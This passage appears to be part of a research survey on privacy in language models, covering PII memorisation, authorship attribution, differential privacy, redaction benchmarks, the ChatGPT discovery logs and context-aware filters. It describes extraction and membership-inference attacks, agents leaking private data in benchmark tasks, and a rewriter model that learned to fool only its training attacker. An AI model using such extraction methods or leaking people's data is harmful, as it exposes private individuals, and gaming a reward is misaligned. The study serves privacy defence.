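Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, measured what a model retains when its training data has been scrubbed, meaning that every identifier a detector finds is masked. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on court cases, Enron emails and reviews of healthcare providers. One of their attacks was designed to detect whether a given sentence had been in the training data. Its score was how often it ranked a training sentence above one from outside, so guessing would score 0.5.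 The attack scored 0.96 on an unprotected model and 0.82 on one trained on scrubbed data, so the second model had still retained a good deal of the wording around the masks.

Someone must already have the sentence to use this attack, so it reveals only that the sentence was in the dataset. That can still matter if everyone in the dataset has the same illness. Scrubbing would also leave Text A, the physics teacher's message, unchanged.

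Lukas and colleagues also showed how a developer can undo its own redaction. They gave an attacker the scrubbed court cases and access to a model fine-tuned on the originals. For each masked identifier, the attacker had 100 candidates and chose the one to which the model gave the highest probability in that sentence. The attacker was right 70% of the time, compared with 1% for random guessing. An organisation that publishes a redacted dataset should therefore not also release a model trained on the unredacted version.

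### When one person's removal exposes another

Removing some people's details from training data can make other people's easier to extract. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted email addresses from the Enron collection into Wikipedia text, each once, and fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 on it. They then prompted the model with 25,000 random snippets of web text and collected every training address in its output. After they deleted those addresses from the data and repeated the fine-tuning from the beginning, the same prompts produced a new set of addresses. They repeated this cycle four times before the prompts produced no more addresses.

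Retraining always involves some randomness, so Borkar and colleagues also fine-tuned five models on the unchanged data. The models trained after a deletion revealed more new addresses than these five did. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses had a similar effect. The newly exposed addresses were already unusually predictable for the original model, which suggests that they had been close to the threshold for extraction.

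This is a problem for developers who delete data one request at a time, because granting one person's request may expose someone who never made one. It isn't a good argument against filtering the whole corpus, because each person's address is safer when the filter removes nearly everyone else's too. In another experiment from the same paper, a model fine-tuned on all the addresses revealed 283 of them, while a model fine-tuned on half revealed only 57. The number of addresses extracted from the first tenth of the collection grew more than sevenfold when the other nine-tenths were also in the data.

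Later training can also cause a model to output an address that it didn't output at first. Borkar and colleagues found 177 such cases. When they removed later training text that contained the names in those addresses and retrained the model, all but 10 of the addresses stopped appearing. A developer who audits a model and finds no leaks may need to repeat the audit after each round of fine-tuning, especially if the new data includes people with similar names.

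### Recognising who wrote a text

The re-identification attacks that used web search looked for facts that matched a person's public record. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who had written it. The models had no web access, no list of candidates and no writing samples to compare it with.

Their largest test used 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the names of their writers had ever been public, so no model could have memorised the answers. One of the researchers had been a programme chair of the conference, and only he handled the reviews. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews, compared with 49% for Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, and 5% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight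 model.

The researchers also collected Reddit comments and short stories published after most of the models' release dates. Fable 5.2's success depended heavily on how much the writer had published:

| Writers | Texts whose writer Fable 5.2 named |
|---|---|
| All Reddit users in the test | 31% |
| Reddit users with no posts in that forum in the past year | 2% |
| Reddit users with 1–50 posts | 13% |
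| Reddit users with more than 500 posts | 69% |
| Fiction writers with no profile on Goodreads, a book-rating site | 4% |
| Fiction writers with more than 10,000 Goodreads ratings | 100% |

Desai and colleagues also gave each model only a name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 correctly named the writers of 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3, and of none by people it rated 0. On Reddit, it named no unfamiliar users at its lower reasoning settings, but about 8% at the highest. For slightly familiar users, the same change raised accuracy from 8% to 38%. More people may therefore be at risk as models use more computation on each question.

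Masking names helps only when the text contains the writer's name. Out of 1,559 published peer reviews, 106 cited the reviewer's own work. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of those, and for 17% of the reviews without such a citation. Its explanations refer to subject matter, spelling, sentence structure and habits of argument, and a detector has no label for any of these. When another model rewrote the comments and reviews to disguise their style, accuracy fell but remained well above zero. Opus 5.5's accuracy on Reddit comments, for example, fell from 16.8% to 10.4%. For 34 stories by authors it knew very well, it named the author of 32 before the rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards.

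The subject of a text can reveal its author even without the style. In a test on 34 new research papers, Opus 5.5 named an author for 12% of the papers from five keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text. Desai and colleagues therefore don't show that models can recognise authors by style alone, but style and subject together are enough to defeat a filter that looks for names.

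These results apply to a narrower group than readers might assume from the headline figure. ICML reviewers are mostly researchers who publish signed papers on the same subjects they review. The Reddit comments were already posted under usernames, so a correct answer revealed nothing new about them, and a username isn't always easy to connect to a real name. The risk is to someone who writes publicly under a name and privately without one. If a company releases redacted chat logs, a well-known blogger may be recognisable in them. The physics teacher is probably safe from this method if they have never published anything. Text A is also very short, and Fable 5.2 named the writer of about 14% of stories under 500 words, compared with 43% of those over 4,000.

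People who are exposed can't remove the auxiliary information, because the model itself holds it and deleting old posts doesn't change the weights of existing models. A developer could mask usernames and bylines in future training data, which should make it harder for a model to connect a style with a name. But masking would also remove much of the information models hold about published authors.

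### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what a model can retain without using a detector. A training procedure A satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in a single record, and for any set S of models that training might produce:

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

S could be all the models that output the doctor's home number when someone asks for it. The formula limits how much more likely training is to produce such a model when the data includes the record with her number. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit fails.

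Suppose that training without the record has a 0.01% chance of producing a model that outputs the number. Ignoring δ, adding the record can raise that chance to at most about 0.07% when ε = 2 (e^ε ≈ 7.4) and about 30% when ε = 8 (e^ε ≈ 2,981). These limits hold against any attacker, and actual leakage is often far lower.

Developers usually enforce the limit by capping how much any record can change the weights in one training step and then adding random noise. Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 this way with ε = 8 and generated about 4 million tokens from each model. They counted the share of identifiers in the training data that appeared in the output, leaving out any that the original GPT-2 could already produce:

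| Training data | No protection | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Court cases | 23.0% | 3.0% |
| Enron emails | 7.2% | 2.3% |
| Healthcare reviews | 13.6% | 6.5% |

The accuracy of the attacker with 100 candidates for each masked identifier also fell, from 70% to 8% on the court cases. The unprotected models sometimes leaked identifiers that occurred only once in the data, but the private models never did.

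That last result fits an objection from Brown and colleagues. Differential privacy limits the effect of one record, but people's secrets spread across several. In their example, Alice texts Bob that she is getting divorced, and Bob tells Charlie. Removing all of Alice's messages would leave the secret in Bob's. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of financial documents, for about a year before publishing, and the contents stayed confidential. Limiting the effect of each message would do little to protect a secret that appeared in thousands of them.

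The protection weakens quickly when a secret is repeated. If it appears in k records, the combined limit is e^(kε). With ε = 2 and seven records, that is e^14, or about 1.2 million, which is no practical limit. A developer could treat everything a user wrote as one record, which would protect secrets that only that user mentions, but it wouldn't help Alice, because Bob is a different user. Lukas and colleagues explain that differential privacy hides who contributed the data, which is often but not always a good substitute for hiding whom the data is about.

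Google trained VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters, under differential privacy from the start, with ε of at most 2. The guarantee treats each sequence of 1,024 tokens as a separate record, even when the sequence is repeated, and the training data could include the same document up to seven times. To test for memorisation, Google gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and compared its next 50 tokens with the original. It found no exact or near matches, whereas every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy had reproduced some of its training text.

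Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, argue that Google's test probably missed the sequences the model was most likely to have memorised. The objection is plausible because Google sampled passages evenly across its sources, so heavily repeated text would make up only a small part of the sample. The test is therefore good evidence about ordinary passages but weaker evidence about a phone number that appears on hundreds of pages.

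The protection also makes the model considerably less capable. VaultGemma answered 11% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 40% for Gemma 3, a non-private model of the same size with a newer training recipe. On easy science questions, the scores were 52% and 71%. Google estimates that VaultGemma is about as useful overall as non-private models from five years earlier. The trivia score probably fell because many of those facts appear in few documents, and the method can't distinguish a rare fact about history from one about a private person.

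Differential privacy and identifier filters partly complement each other. If Text A appeared once in a training corpus, differential privacy would limit how much of it the model could retain, including the chemotherapy, which no identifier filter would mark. A filter is more useful for a phone number that appears on hundreds of pages, because it can remove every copy it recognises. Neither does much to protect a secret that many people discuss in their own words. Differential privacy applied per sequence would also do little for a Reddit user with more than 500 posts, whose writing habits are spread over hundreds of records.

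Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people explicitly intended for the public. That would keep private chats such as Text A out of the corpus. It would do little to protect the writers Fable 5.2 recognises most easily, because many of them have published a great deal of text intended for the public.

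## Do detectors flag what people consider harmful?

A detector's F1 score measures its agreement with labels that somebody else chose. To find out whether it marks what people want hidden, researchers have to ask them. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* (2025) describes an early version of Privacy Filter as "aligning closely with human judgment in real-world tests". A benchmark from June 2026 allows an outside check on the version OpenAI later released.

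### What 85 people chose to hide

In *REDACTIONBENCH*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) assembled 200 documents, each of a different kind, including psychotherapy notes, pay stubs, police reports and server logs. For 101 of them, they started from real documents and used language models to fill in plausible details. They generated the other 99. The typical document has 108 labelled spans, compared with three to seven in the synthetic test sets that developers commonly use.

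The labels divide each document into three kinds of text. Mandatory spans, such as passwords, are unsafe to share in any setting. Contextual spans may need hiding, depending on facts that the document doesn't establish. Everything else is a gap, which a filter should leave unchanged. In a sample vehicle record, the chassis number and the licence plate are mandatory, while "2015 Nissan Rogue" is contextual.

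The researchers then recruited 85 US residents with university degrees and gave each one passages of up to 25 lines from 10 or 11 documents. Participants could read the rest of each document but didn't see the labels. They decided only whether to redact something.

| Kind of text | Items | How often participants redacted it | How often two participants disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 590 | 89.4% | 18.3% |
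| Contextual | 1,928 | 47.7% | 32.9% |
| Gap | 5,109 | 5.9% | 10.2% |

Participants therefore matched the labels on 89.4% of the mandatory items and 94.1% of the gaps. The 47.7% is how often people chose to redact items with contextual labels, which leave the choice open. The paper's abstract describes this figure as a failure to agree with those labels, but labels that allow either choice give participants nothing to agree or disagree with.

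Participants partly agreed about which contextual items to hide, although a redaction rate near one half could by itself also result from guessing. If a share p of people would redact an item, two people chosen at random disagree about it with probability 2p(1 − p). If p were 0.477 for every contextual item, pairs would disagree about 50% of the time. The last column shows that they disagreed 33% of the time.

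A 79 to 21 split on every contextual item would produce 33% disagreement. If the splits vary from item to item, the average minority is at least 21%. A filter that always sided with the majority would therefore go against at least a fifth of individual decisions about contextual text. Better detection would not change that, because people want different things. Some participants redacted nearly all the contextual items and others hardly any, which suggests that a strictness setting would satisfy more people than any fixed policy.

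People may disagree about privacy less than these numbers indicate, because the contextual class includes some punctuation. In the sample vehicle record, the quotation marks around the chassis number count as two contextual items, and whether someone covers a quotation mark reveals little about their view of privacy. Participants received many passages with some text already redacted, not always correctly, and those who started closer to the labels tended to finish closer to them. This could have raised the agreement on mandatory items.

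The instructions also asked participants to consider the type of document, which does not specify who would receive it. Under contextual integrity, people need to know the recipient to judge whether sharing information is appropriate. One participant might imagine a pay stub going to a mortgage lender and leave the salary in, while another might imagine it on a public website and remove the salary. Both could be right, and they might agree if they knew who would receive the document.

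### R-Score

Brynjólfsson and colleagues designed a metric, R-Score, for text on which people disagree. In simplified notation:

R-Score = C / (M + K + F)

M is the number of mandatory items. The detector's coverage of each item is scored from 0 to 1, and C is the sum of those scores. K is a penalty for covering only part of a contextual span, and F is a penalty for redacting gaps.

In the invented sentence "Ana Ruiz, a physics teacher, rang from 555 0142 about her appointment", the name and the phone number are mandatory and "physics teacher" is contextual. If a detector masks the whole name, the second half of the phone number and the word "appointment", then C is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, M is 2, K is 0 and F is 1, so the score is 1.5/3, or 0.50.

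If the detector also masks "physics teacher", the score stays at 0.50, because masking an entire contextual span doesn't affect the score. If it masks only "physics", it covers 7 of the span's 15 characters, so K becomes 8/15 and the score falls to 0.42.

The results below are R-Scores, which are lower than F1 scores for the same output. The detector in the earlier example that found 8 of 10 identifiers and raised 4 false alarms had an F1 of 0.73. Its R-Score would be 8/(10 + 4), or 0.57, if each false alarm counted once.

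| | All 200 documents | 48 documents from the user study |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Participants' majority decisions | – | 0.77 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Best other small detector on all 200 | 0.47 | 0.56 |

The first four are large general-purpose models from early 2026, which redacted the documents with file-editing tools. The paper's introduction gives 0.71 and 0.81 as averages for this class of model, but each is the best model's score in its column.

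Privacy Filter does well for its size, scoring about the same on the full set as Qwen3.5, which has nearly 400 billion parameters. Privacy Filter's scores vary widely by kind of document, from 0.78 on legal and academic papers to 0.23 on computer logs. The scores in the second column are higher largely because the user study left out code, logs and other machine-readable files.

GPT-5.4's lead over the participants is weak evidence that it judges privacy better than people do. A high R-Score requires close agreement with the researchers' mandatory labels and precise boundaries around each redaction. People lost points mostly by redacting imprecisely or too much. Language models also helped prepare the labels in documents with hundreds of items, which may favour models that make similar choices.

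Leaving contextual spans optional is sensible given the disagreement, because penalising either choice would reward detectors for matching the labeller's preference. But 77% of the labelled items in the user study were contextual, so in most documents R-Score gives no credit for good decisions about most of the text that might matter.

Text A, the physics teacher's message, has no mandatory items. For such documents, the metric has a special rule that counts only the contextual spans a detector attempts, each of which can earn a point. Suppose the labels mark "physics", "girls' school", "chemotherapy" and "half-term" as contextual. A filter that cleanly masked all four would score 4/4. A filter that masked only "half-term" would also get a perfect score, 1/1, while leaving "chemotherapy" in the text.

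### Sensitive topics in real chats

Unlike documents such as tax forms, conversations with chatbots often aren't full of names and numbers, and people may want them kept private for reasons that have little to do with identifiers. In *Trust No Bot* (2024), Mireshghallah and colleagues examined what people had disclosed in real conversations with ChatGPT and found that looking for identifiers misses sensitive topics common in such chats, including sexual preferences and drug use. The models those people used are long out of date, but the finding concerns what users write, and newer evidence supports it. When Du and colleagues had agents extract facts from Reddit histories, the agents found far more sensitive details than identifiers.

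In 2025, some ChatGPT conversations appeared in search results after users created links to share them, which many of those users had not expected. According to the National Law Review, the Washington Post analysed 47,000 such chats and found email addresses, phone numbers and intimate details that could identify people even without their names. Other researchers read 1,000 leaked conversations, some of which gave full names, addresses and ID numbers. Those 1,000 conversations totalled more than 43 million words, an average of about 43,000 each. That is far more than Text A contains, and re-identification gets easier as text accumulates.

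Nobody had filtered these chats before they became public, so they aren't evidence that a detector failed. A good detector would have removed the email addresses, phone numbers and ID numbers, which would have helped the people concerned, but it would have left most of the intimate details.

Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* discusses an exposed chat in which a user asks for help with a complaint to a deputy commissioner of police and wants the authorities to stop a man from going abroad. The chat includes the names of the user's children. Techdirt argues that removing the account details wouldn't have hidden the user's identity for long. This is a good argument against relying on that step alone, but it is weaker against a filter that reads the text, because a name detector should have caught the children's names. With those names removed, a stranger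 might not be able to identify the user, but the man almost certainly could, and he may be the reader the user had most reason to fear.

### The 20 million ChatGPT logs

In the copyright suit that the New York Times and other news organisations brought against OpenAI, the company filtered a very large collection of chats, and both sides argued publicly about the result. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes the collection as a random sample of consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. The company said it was removing identifying information, passwords and other sensitive information.

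Two days later, in a letter to Judge Wang on 14 November, OpenAI (2025) described the process more narrowly and objected to her calling the de-identification "exhaustive". It said the process was "not designed to scrub" material that is private but doesn't directly identify anyone, such as source code, trading strategies, medical details and financial information. Under that plan, Text A would have gone to the newspapers' lawyers unchanged.

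Ten days after the letter, OpenAI (2025) wrote in a brief to District Judge Stein that people use ChatGPT to draft intimate letters, ask about their immigration status and manage their money. It argued that strangers reading these conversations would intrude on users even if nobody could tell whose they were. This is an argument against premise 3, that text nobody can tie to a person cannot harm that person. OpenAI also argued against premise 2, citing the internet company AOL's 2006 release of 650,000 users' search queries without their names. Two New York Times reporters identified one of the users from her searches.

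OpenAI had a strong interest in making de-identification sound weak, because it wanted to hand over fewer chats. The newspapers had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of the 20 million conversations, or 200 to 1,200, were relevant to their claims. They later argued for a much higher share, which OpenAI disputed. Still, OpenAI's admission in court about what its own process leaves in the text is fairly good evidence, and the company had also given the court two sworn declarations describing that process.

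OpenAI warned in the same letter that if it had to produce all 20 million chats, it would extend the de-identification, which would take about two more weeks. Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026) report in *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says* that ten days later, Judge Wang found that OpenAI had redacted far too much and told it to redo the work quickly and redact less.

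According to *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, the newspapers' filings describe billions of redactions that hid the names of news outlets and the bylines of journalists. Even two billion redactions would average 100 per conversation. The newspapers' lawyers wanted to know whether ChatGPT had reproduced their clients' articles, and an obvious way to look for them is to search for the name of the newspaper or the reporter.

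A detector that marks every name would be correct to mark a byline. But journalists sign their articles so that readers will know who wrote them, and removing a byline that a newspaper has already printed protects nobody. Premise 4, that leaving in what the detector flags would cause harm, is therefore false in a large number of cases.

It isn't clear how much of this redaction was detector error. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that the newspapers asked for penalties in July, accusing OpenAI of hiding evidence and misrepresenting its ability to search its data. If OpenAI chose to redact too much, the case shows how a party can use a privacy filter to withhold evidence. If it set a detector to miss as little as possible, the result resembles the damage that Maier and colleagues' thirteen combined detectors did to the Enron emails.

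The newspapers' complaint about what OpenAI removed and OpenAI's letter about what it planned to leave in can both be true of the same logs. The extended process may also have removed some of the medical and financial details, and OpenAI may have restored some of them after the judge told it to remove less. It is therefore uncertain how much of that material remains in the logs.

In March, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

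### Names that ChatGPT would not write

Filters on a model's output can also raise false alarms. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off its reply whenever it was about to write certain names. One was "David Mayer", which OpenAI said a tool had flagged by mistake. Some of the other names belonged to people whom earlier versions had falsely accused of crimes or misconduct. Blocking those names had a clear purpose, because it made the false accusations harder to repeat.

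Blocking one person's name also affects everyone else who shares it. Suppose that 500 people have the same name, one of them has asked for protection, and users ask about all of them equally often. Only one in 500 blocked replies would concern the person who asked for protection. The other 499 people would be harder to write about. A teacher with a pupil of that name couldn't get ChatGPT to finish a class list, and a job applicant with that name couldn't get help with a covering letter that included it.

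In a standard test whose labels mark every person's name as an identifier, all 500 blocked replies count as correct detections, so precision is 100%. If a block counts as correct only when it protects the person it was meant for, precision is 0.2%, or 1 reply in 500.

Data about organisations causes similar false alarms. *Detecting Contextually Sensitive Data with AI* (Telkamp, Rabier and colleagues, 2025) examines tables that aid agencies publish. An email address in these tables may belong to a person or to an office. Presidio and Google's equivalent tool flag both because they treat anything that matches a known type as sensitive.

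Telkamp and colleagues also describe a harm that a search for personal data would miss. A hospital's coordinates are useful public information in most countries, but in a war they can help someone attack it. The coordinates identify a building rather than a person, and the people at risk are whoever is inside.

### Cases and frequencies

These cases show that both kinds of failure happen, but not how often. Reporters look for striking examples and rarely write about an exposed chat that harmed nobody. The cases are also biased in the other direction. When a filter removes a phone number that a stalker would have used, nobody finds out, so there are almost no cases of prevented harm to collect.

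A random sample is more informative. Techdirt reports that the Post's journalists read 500 randomly chosen chats from their 47,000. If 25 of the 500 contained a story that acquaintances could recognise, the rate in the whole collection would be about 5%, give or take about two percentage points. That estimate would apply only to chats that users had chosen to share by a link, and people probably share their most private conversations less often. It would also measure how often chats contain something that could do harm, not how often harm follows.

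No study found so far compares detectors' scores with harm that people later suffered. Such a study would be hard to do. If a weak filter led to harm for one person in 10,000 and a better one halved that rate, researchers would need to follow about 470,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to learn of each harm and trace it to the text, which is difficult because, for example, a rejected job applicant seldom knows what the employer read.

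## Filters that judge context

An identifier filter treats a phone number the same way whether a clinic is publishing it or a stalker is asking for it. Language models can take more of the situation into account, and researchers have used them to build filters whose output depends on what information a task requires, who will receive the text, or what a reader could still work out from it.

### Keeping the details a question needs

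*CAPID* (Ponomarenko, Abedini and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter for questions that people send to an outside chatbot. In the paper's example, a warehouse supervisor with chronic back pain, who lives in Springfield and has two children, asks how to feel less tired after long shifts. If a filter masks every personal detail, the chatbot can give only general advice. CAPID masks the town and the children but keeps the job and the back pain.

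To train the filter, the researchers had language models write messages that mixed personal details needed to answer the question with details that weren't. Five annotators corrected the labels, which left 2,307 examples. The researchers then fine-tuned two Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, which an organisation can run on its own machines. Each model marks every personal detail, gives its type, and labels it as relevant or irrelevant to the question. The filter masks the irrelevant details.

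They tested it on 150 excerpts from Reddit:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Relevance labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.72 | 0.50 | – |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.76 | 0.91 | 69% |
| CAPID, 8 billion parameters | 0.86 | 0.81 | 80% |

Presidio's low recall is partly an effect of the labels, which include health, beliefs and appearance.

The usefulness test compared two GPT-4 answers to each question, one written with every detected detail masked and the other with only the irrelevant details masked. GPT-4 rated the second answer better in 80% of the Reddit cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 79%. But the filter used for the first answer also hides illnesses and occupations. An ordinary identifier filter would have kept the supervisor's back pain, as CAPID did, so the 80% doesn't show how much CAPID improves on an ordinary filter.

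CAPID also lets through many details that the question doesn't need. It found unnecessary details in the Reddit excerpts but labelled only 68% of them as irrelevant. Ponomarenko and colleagues didn't test whether anyone could identify the writers from what was left.

If the teacher in Text A adds a question about sick leave, the filter should keep the mention of chemotherapy and its timing, and probably mask "physics" and "girls' school". Masking those details makes the teacher harder to recognise, though the chatbot company still learns that the account holder has cancer. If a patient pastes in Text B and asks which number to ring, the filter should keep the clinic's number because it is relevant to the question.

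### Checking a flow against the law

CAPID's filtering depends on the question but not on the recipient. In *Privacy Checklist*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn all of HIPAA into a checklist of roles, types of information and rules. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), who extended the approach to the GDPR and the EU's AI Act in *PrivaCI-Bench*, report that the checklist contains 230 norms that permit a flow of information and 31 that forbid one. Barth and colleagues had expressed the same division into positive and negative norms in logic.

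In the *PrivaCI-Bench* design, a model breaks a case into separate flows of information and records the sender, recipient, subject, type of information, purpose and consent for each. A case might mention a stationery company and its advertising emails, whereas the GDPR refers to "controllers" and "personal data". A map of about 9,000 roles and 8,000 types of information links the everyday words to the legal ones, which makes it possible to find the relevant provisions. A model then decides whether the law permits each flow, prohibits it or doesn't apply.

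Li and colleagues tested how well models make that last decision with different kinds of help. Llama-3.1-8B was right on 78% of HIPAA cases by itself and on 88% when a search program supplied provisions. On GDPR cases, the same kind of search lowered Llama's accuracy from 85% to 77% and Mistral-7B's from 72% to 43%. Accuracy improved consistently when the researchers supplied the correct parameters and the provisions that applied, so the drop probably comes from retrieving the wrong provisions.

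These scores are weak evidence that a model would catch violations. Only 19 of the HIPAA cases involve a prohibited flow, so a model that never found a violation could still be right about 91% of the time. In the GDPR set, the prohibited examples are real enforcement cases, while the permitted ones are company privacy policies and generated stories, so a model may be able to tell them apart by the kind of writing. The models tested came out between 2023 and early 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

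A HIPAA checklist would forbid the teacher's doctor from telling the head about the chemotherapy without authorisation. It would not apply to Text A when sent to an ordinary chatbot, which HIPAA doesn't cover. It would correctly pass Text B, because the page contains no patient's information. Li and colleagues accept that the law misses many social norms and treat it as a minimum.

### Microsoft's checker and its trained models

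Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* summarises two 2025 papers in which a model judges whether sharing information is appropriate. Both concern agents, which can read a user's files and send messages on the user's behalf.

The first system, PrivacyChecker, runs just before the agent acts. In a single prompt, a model lists the information flows, describes each by the five parameters of contextual integrity, decides whether to allow or withhold it, and gives a reason. PrivacyChecker can also apply the operator's rules, such as keeping phone numbers private. The agent then writes its message from the allowed information.

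On PrivacyLens, a benchmark of such tasks, the checker reduced GPT-4o's leakage rate from 33.1% to 8.3% and DeepSeek-R1's from 36.1% to 7.3%. Microsoft reports that the agents could still complete their tasks. The checker helped less in more complicated tasks. With live tools such as email and a notes app, it reduced o3's rate from 24.3% to 6.7% in tasks with two tools, but only from 28.6% to 16.7% in tasks with three.

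The other paper tries to build this judgement into the model. The model is first prompted to reason about which details the task needs. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model by rewarding it for completing the task with appropriate information and penalising inappropriate disclosures. Another model scores helpfulness out of 3.

| Model | Leakage: original | Reasoning prompt | After training | Helpfulness: original | Reasoning prompt | After training |
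|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 47.9% | 28.8% | 31.1% | 1.78 | 1.17 | 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.3% | 44.8% | 33.7% | 1.99 | 2.13 | 2.08 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.9% | 42.8% | 33.9% | 2.37 | 2.27 | 2.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.2% | 21.3% | 18.5% | 1.05 | 1.29 | 1.18 |

Training reduced leakage by a third or more for the first three models with almost no loss of helpfulness, but they still leaked about a third of the time. Llama's leakage didn't fall at all, but its helpfulness was very low even before training, so its low leakage may reflect how little it accomplished.

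Later fine-tuning may also weaken the effects of this kind of training. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning for other purposes can damage a model's ability to tell which stored facts belong in a message. A separate checker is easier to leave unchanged when a developer updates the main model.

When an assistant emails the head to request the teacher's leave, a checker that works as intended would keep the name and dates but leave out any mention of chemotherapy, because according to Text A the head must not know about it. The checker should also let an assistant give a patient the number in Text B, but stop it from putting the doctor's home number in a post that encourages harassment.

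### Rewriting until a model can no longer guess

A message can still give its writer away after a filter has chosen which details to keep. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, therefore used the attack from their earlier Reddit experiment as part of the defence. Their method, adversarial anonymisation, repeats three steps:

1. One model reads the text and tries to infer a list of facts about the writer, such as age and location, explaining which clues it used.
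2. Another model removes those clues or makes them vaguer.
3. The first model tries again on the new text. The process stops when it can't infer any of the facts, or after a set number of rounds.

For example, a commenter mentions walking over to see the "left shark" live after final exams. The left shark was a dancer in the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show in Glendale, Arizona. The comment contains no place name for a detector to mark, but the attacking model can report the clue and the rewriting model can remove it.

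GPT-4 inferred 86.7% of the labelled facts about 426 Reddit profiles from the original comments. It inferred 66.3% after Microsoft's Azure tool removed identifiers and similar details, and 41.6% after five rounds of rewriting. The difference between the two methods was largest for precise facts. After three rounds of rewriting, GPT-4 named the right city 1.3% of the time, compared with 24.6% after Azure, but it still named the right country 46.1% of the time.

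The rewritten text was also easier to use. In one study, 50 participants rated whether they would post the anonymised version of a synthetic comment in place of the original. On a scale from 0 to 1, rewriting averaged 0.93 and Azure 0.37. People writing on Reddit don't want their comments full of asterisks, but a hospital might prefer masking because it shows where a record was changed.

Later work has refined the feedback and shrunk the model. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) also gives the rewriter the words that most influenced the attacker's guess. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *GRASP*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to do the attacking, rewriting and checking on the user's own device. They compared it with other methods on comments by invented people, including a harder set in which the clues depend more on context:

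| Method | Facts inferred | Usefulness | Facts inferred, hard set | Usefulness, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 62.0% | 1.00 | 78.1% | 1.00 |
| Azure | 61.0% | 0.95 | 73.4% | 0.92 |
| Repeated rewriting with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5% | 0.88 | 45.4% | 0.88 |
| GRASP, best balance | 26.0% | 0.82 | 37.9% | 0.78 |
| GRASP, most private | 19.5% | 0.68 | 33.2% | 0.71 |

Azure made almost no difference on the main set, presumably because the comments state so few of these facts outright. GRASP hid the most, but the usefulness score makes the result look better than it is because it averages readability, absence of invented content and preservation of meaning. At GRASP's most private setting, the text was very readable, but the score for meaning alone was 0.42 on the main set and 0.36 on the hard one. Guesses about income stayed almost as accurate.

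When the training reward penalised only the attacker's correct guesses, the model learned to disguise clues just enough to mislead that attacker, and a stronger attacker recovered the facts. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh therefore penalised every confident guess, right or wrong, which pushed the model to delete the clues.

GRASP hides eight kinds of fact, but health isn't one of them. In Text A, it would probably remove the mentions of physics and the girls' school but might leave the chemotherapy. If it also hid health facts, a thorough rewrite might read "I work at a school and will be busy soon", which wouldn't help someone asking about sick leave. Rewriting is a poor fit for Text B because the text is meant to give people the number. Staab and colleagues make the same point about users who post an email address so that others can write to them.

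### Agents with mail, calendars and memory

The newest tests give agents working applications and track what information reaches the wrong people. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests 12 agents on 936 tasks in 11 environments, including Gmail, Slack and a calendar. In one task, a recruiter asks the agent to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate. An agent running GPT-6 Astra finds the candidate's background check in the files and includes it.

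The agents completed between 94% and 99% of the tasks. The share of tasks with at least one leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent framework. The same model's leak rate could differ by more than ten percentage points depending on the software around it.

| Type of information | Average share leaked |
|---|---|
| Personal preferences | 84.7% |
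| Booking details | 76.5% |
| Social Security numbers | 29.4% |
| Credit-card information | 17.1% |

These figures don't estimate how often agents leak in daily use, because Guo and colleagues wrote instructions that invite oversharing, such as a request for a self-contained briefing, and kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked something. That selection may have favoured tasks with contextual details. Even so, an output filter for identifiers would mostly block the information these agents already protect best. The filter would still be worth having, since a 29.4% leak rate for Social Security numbers is alarming.

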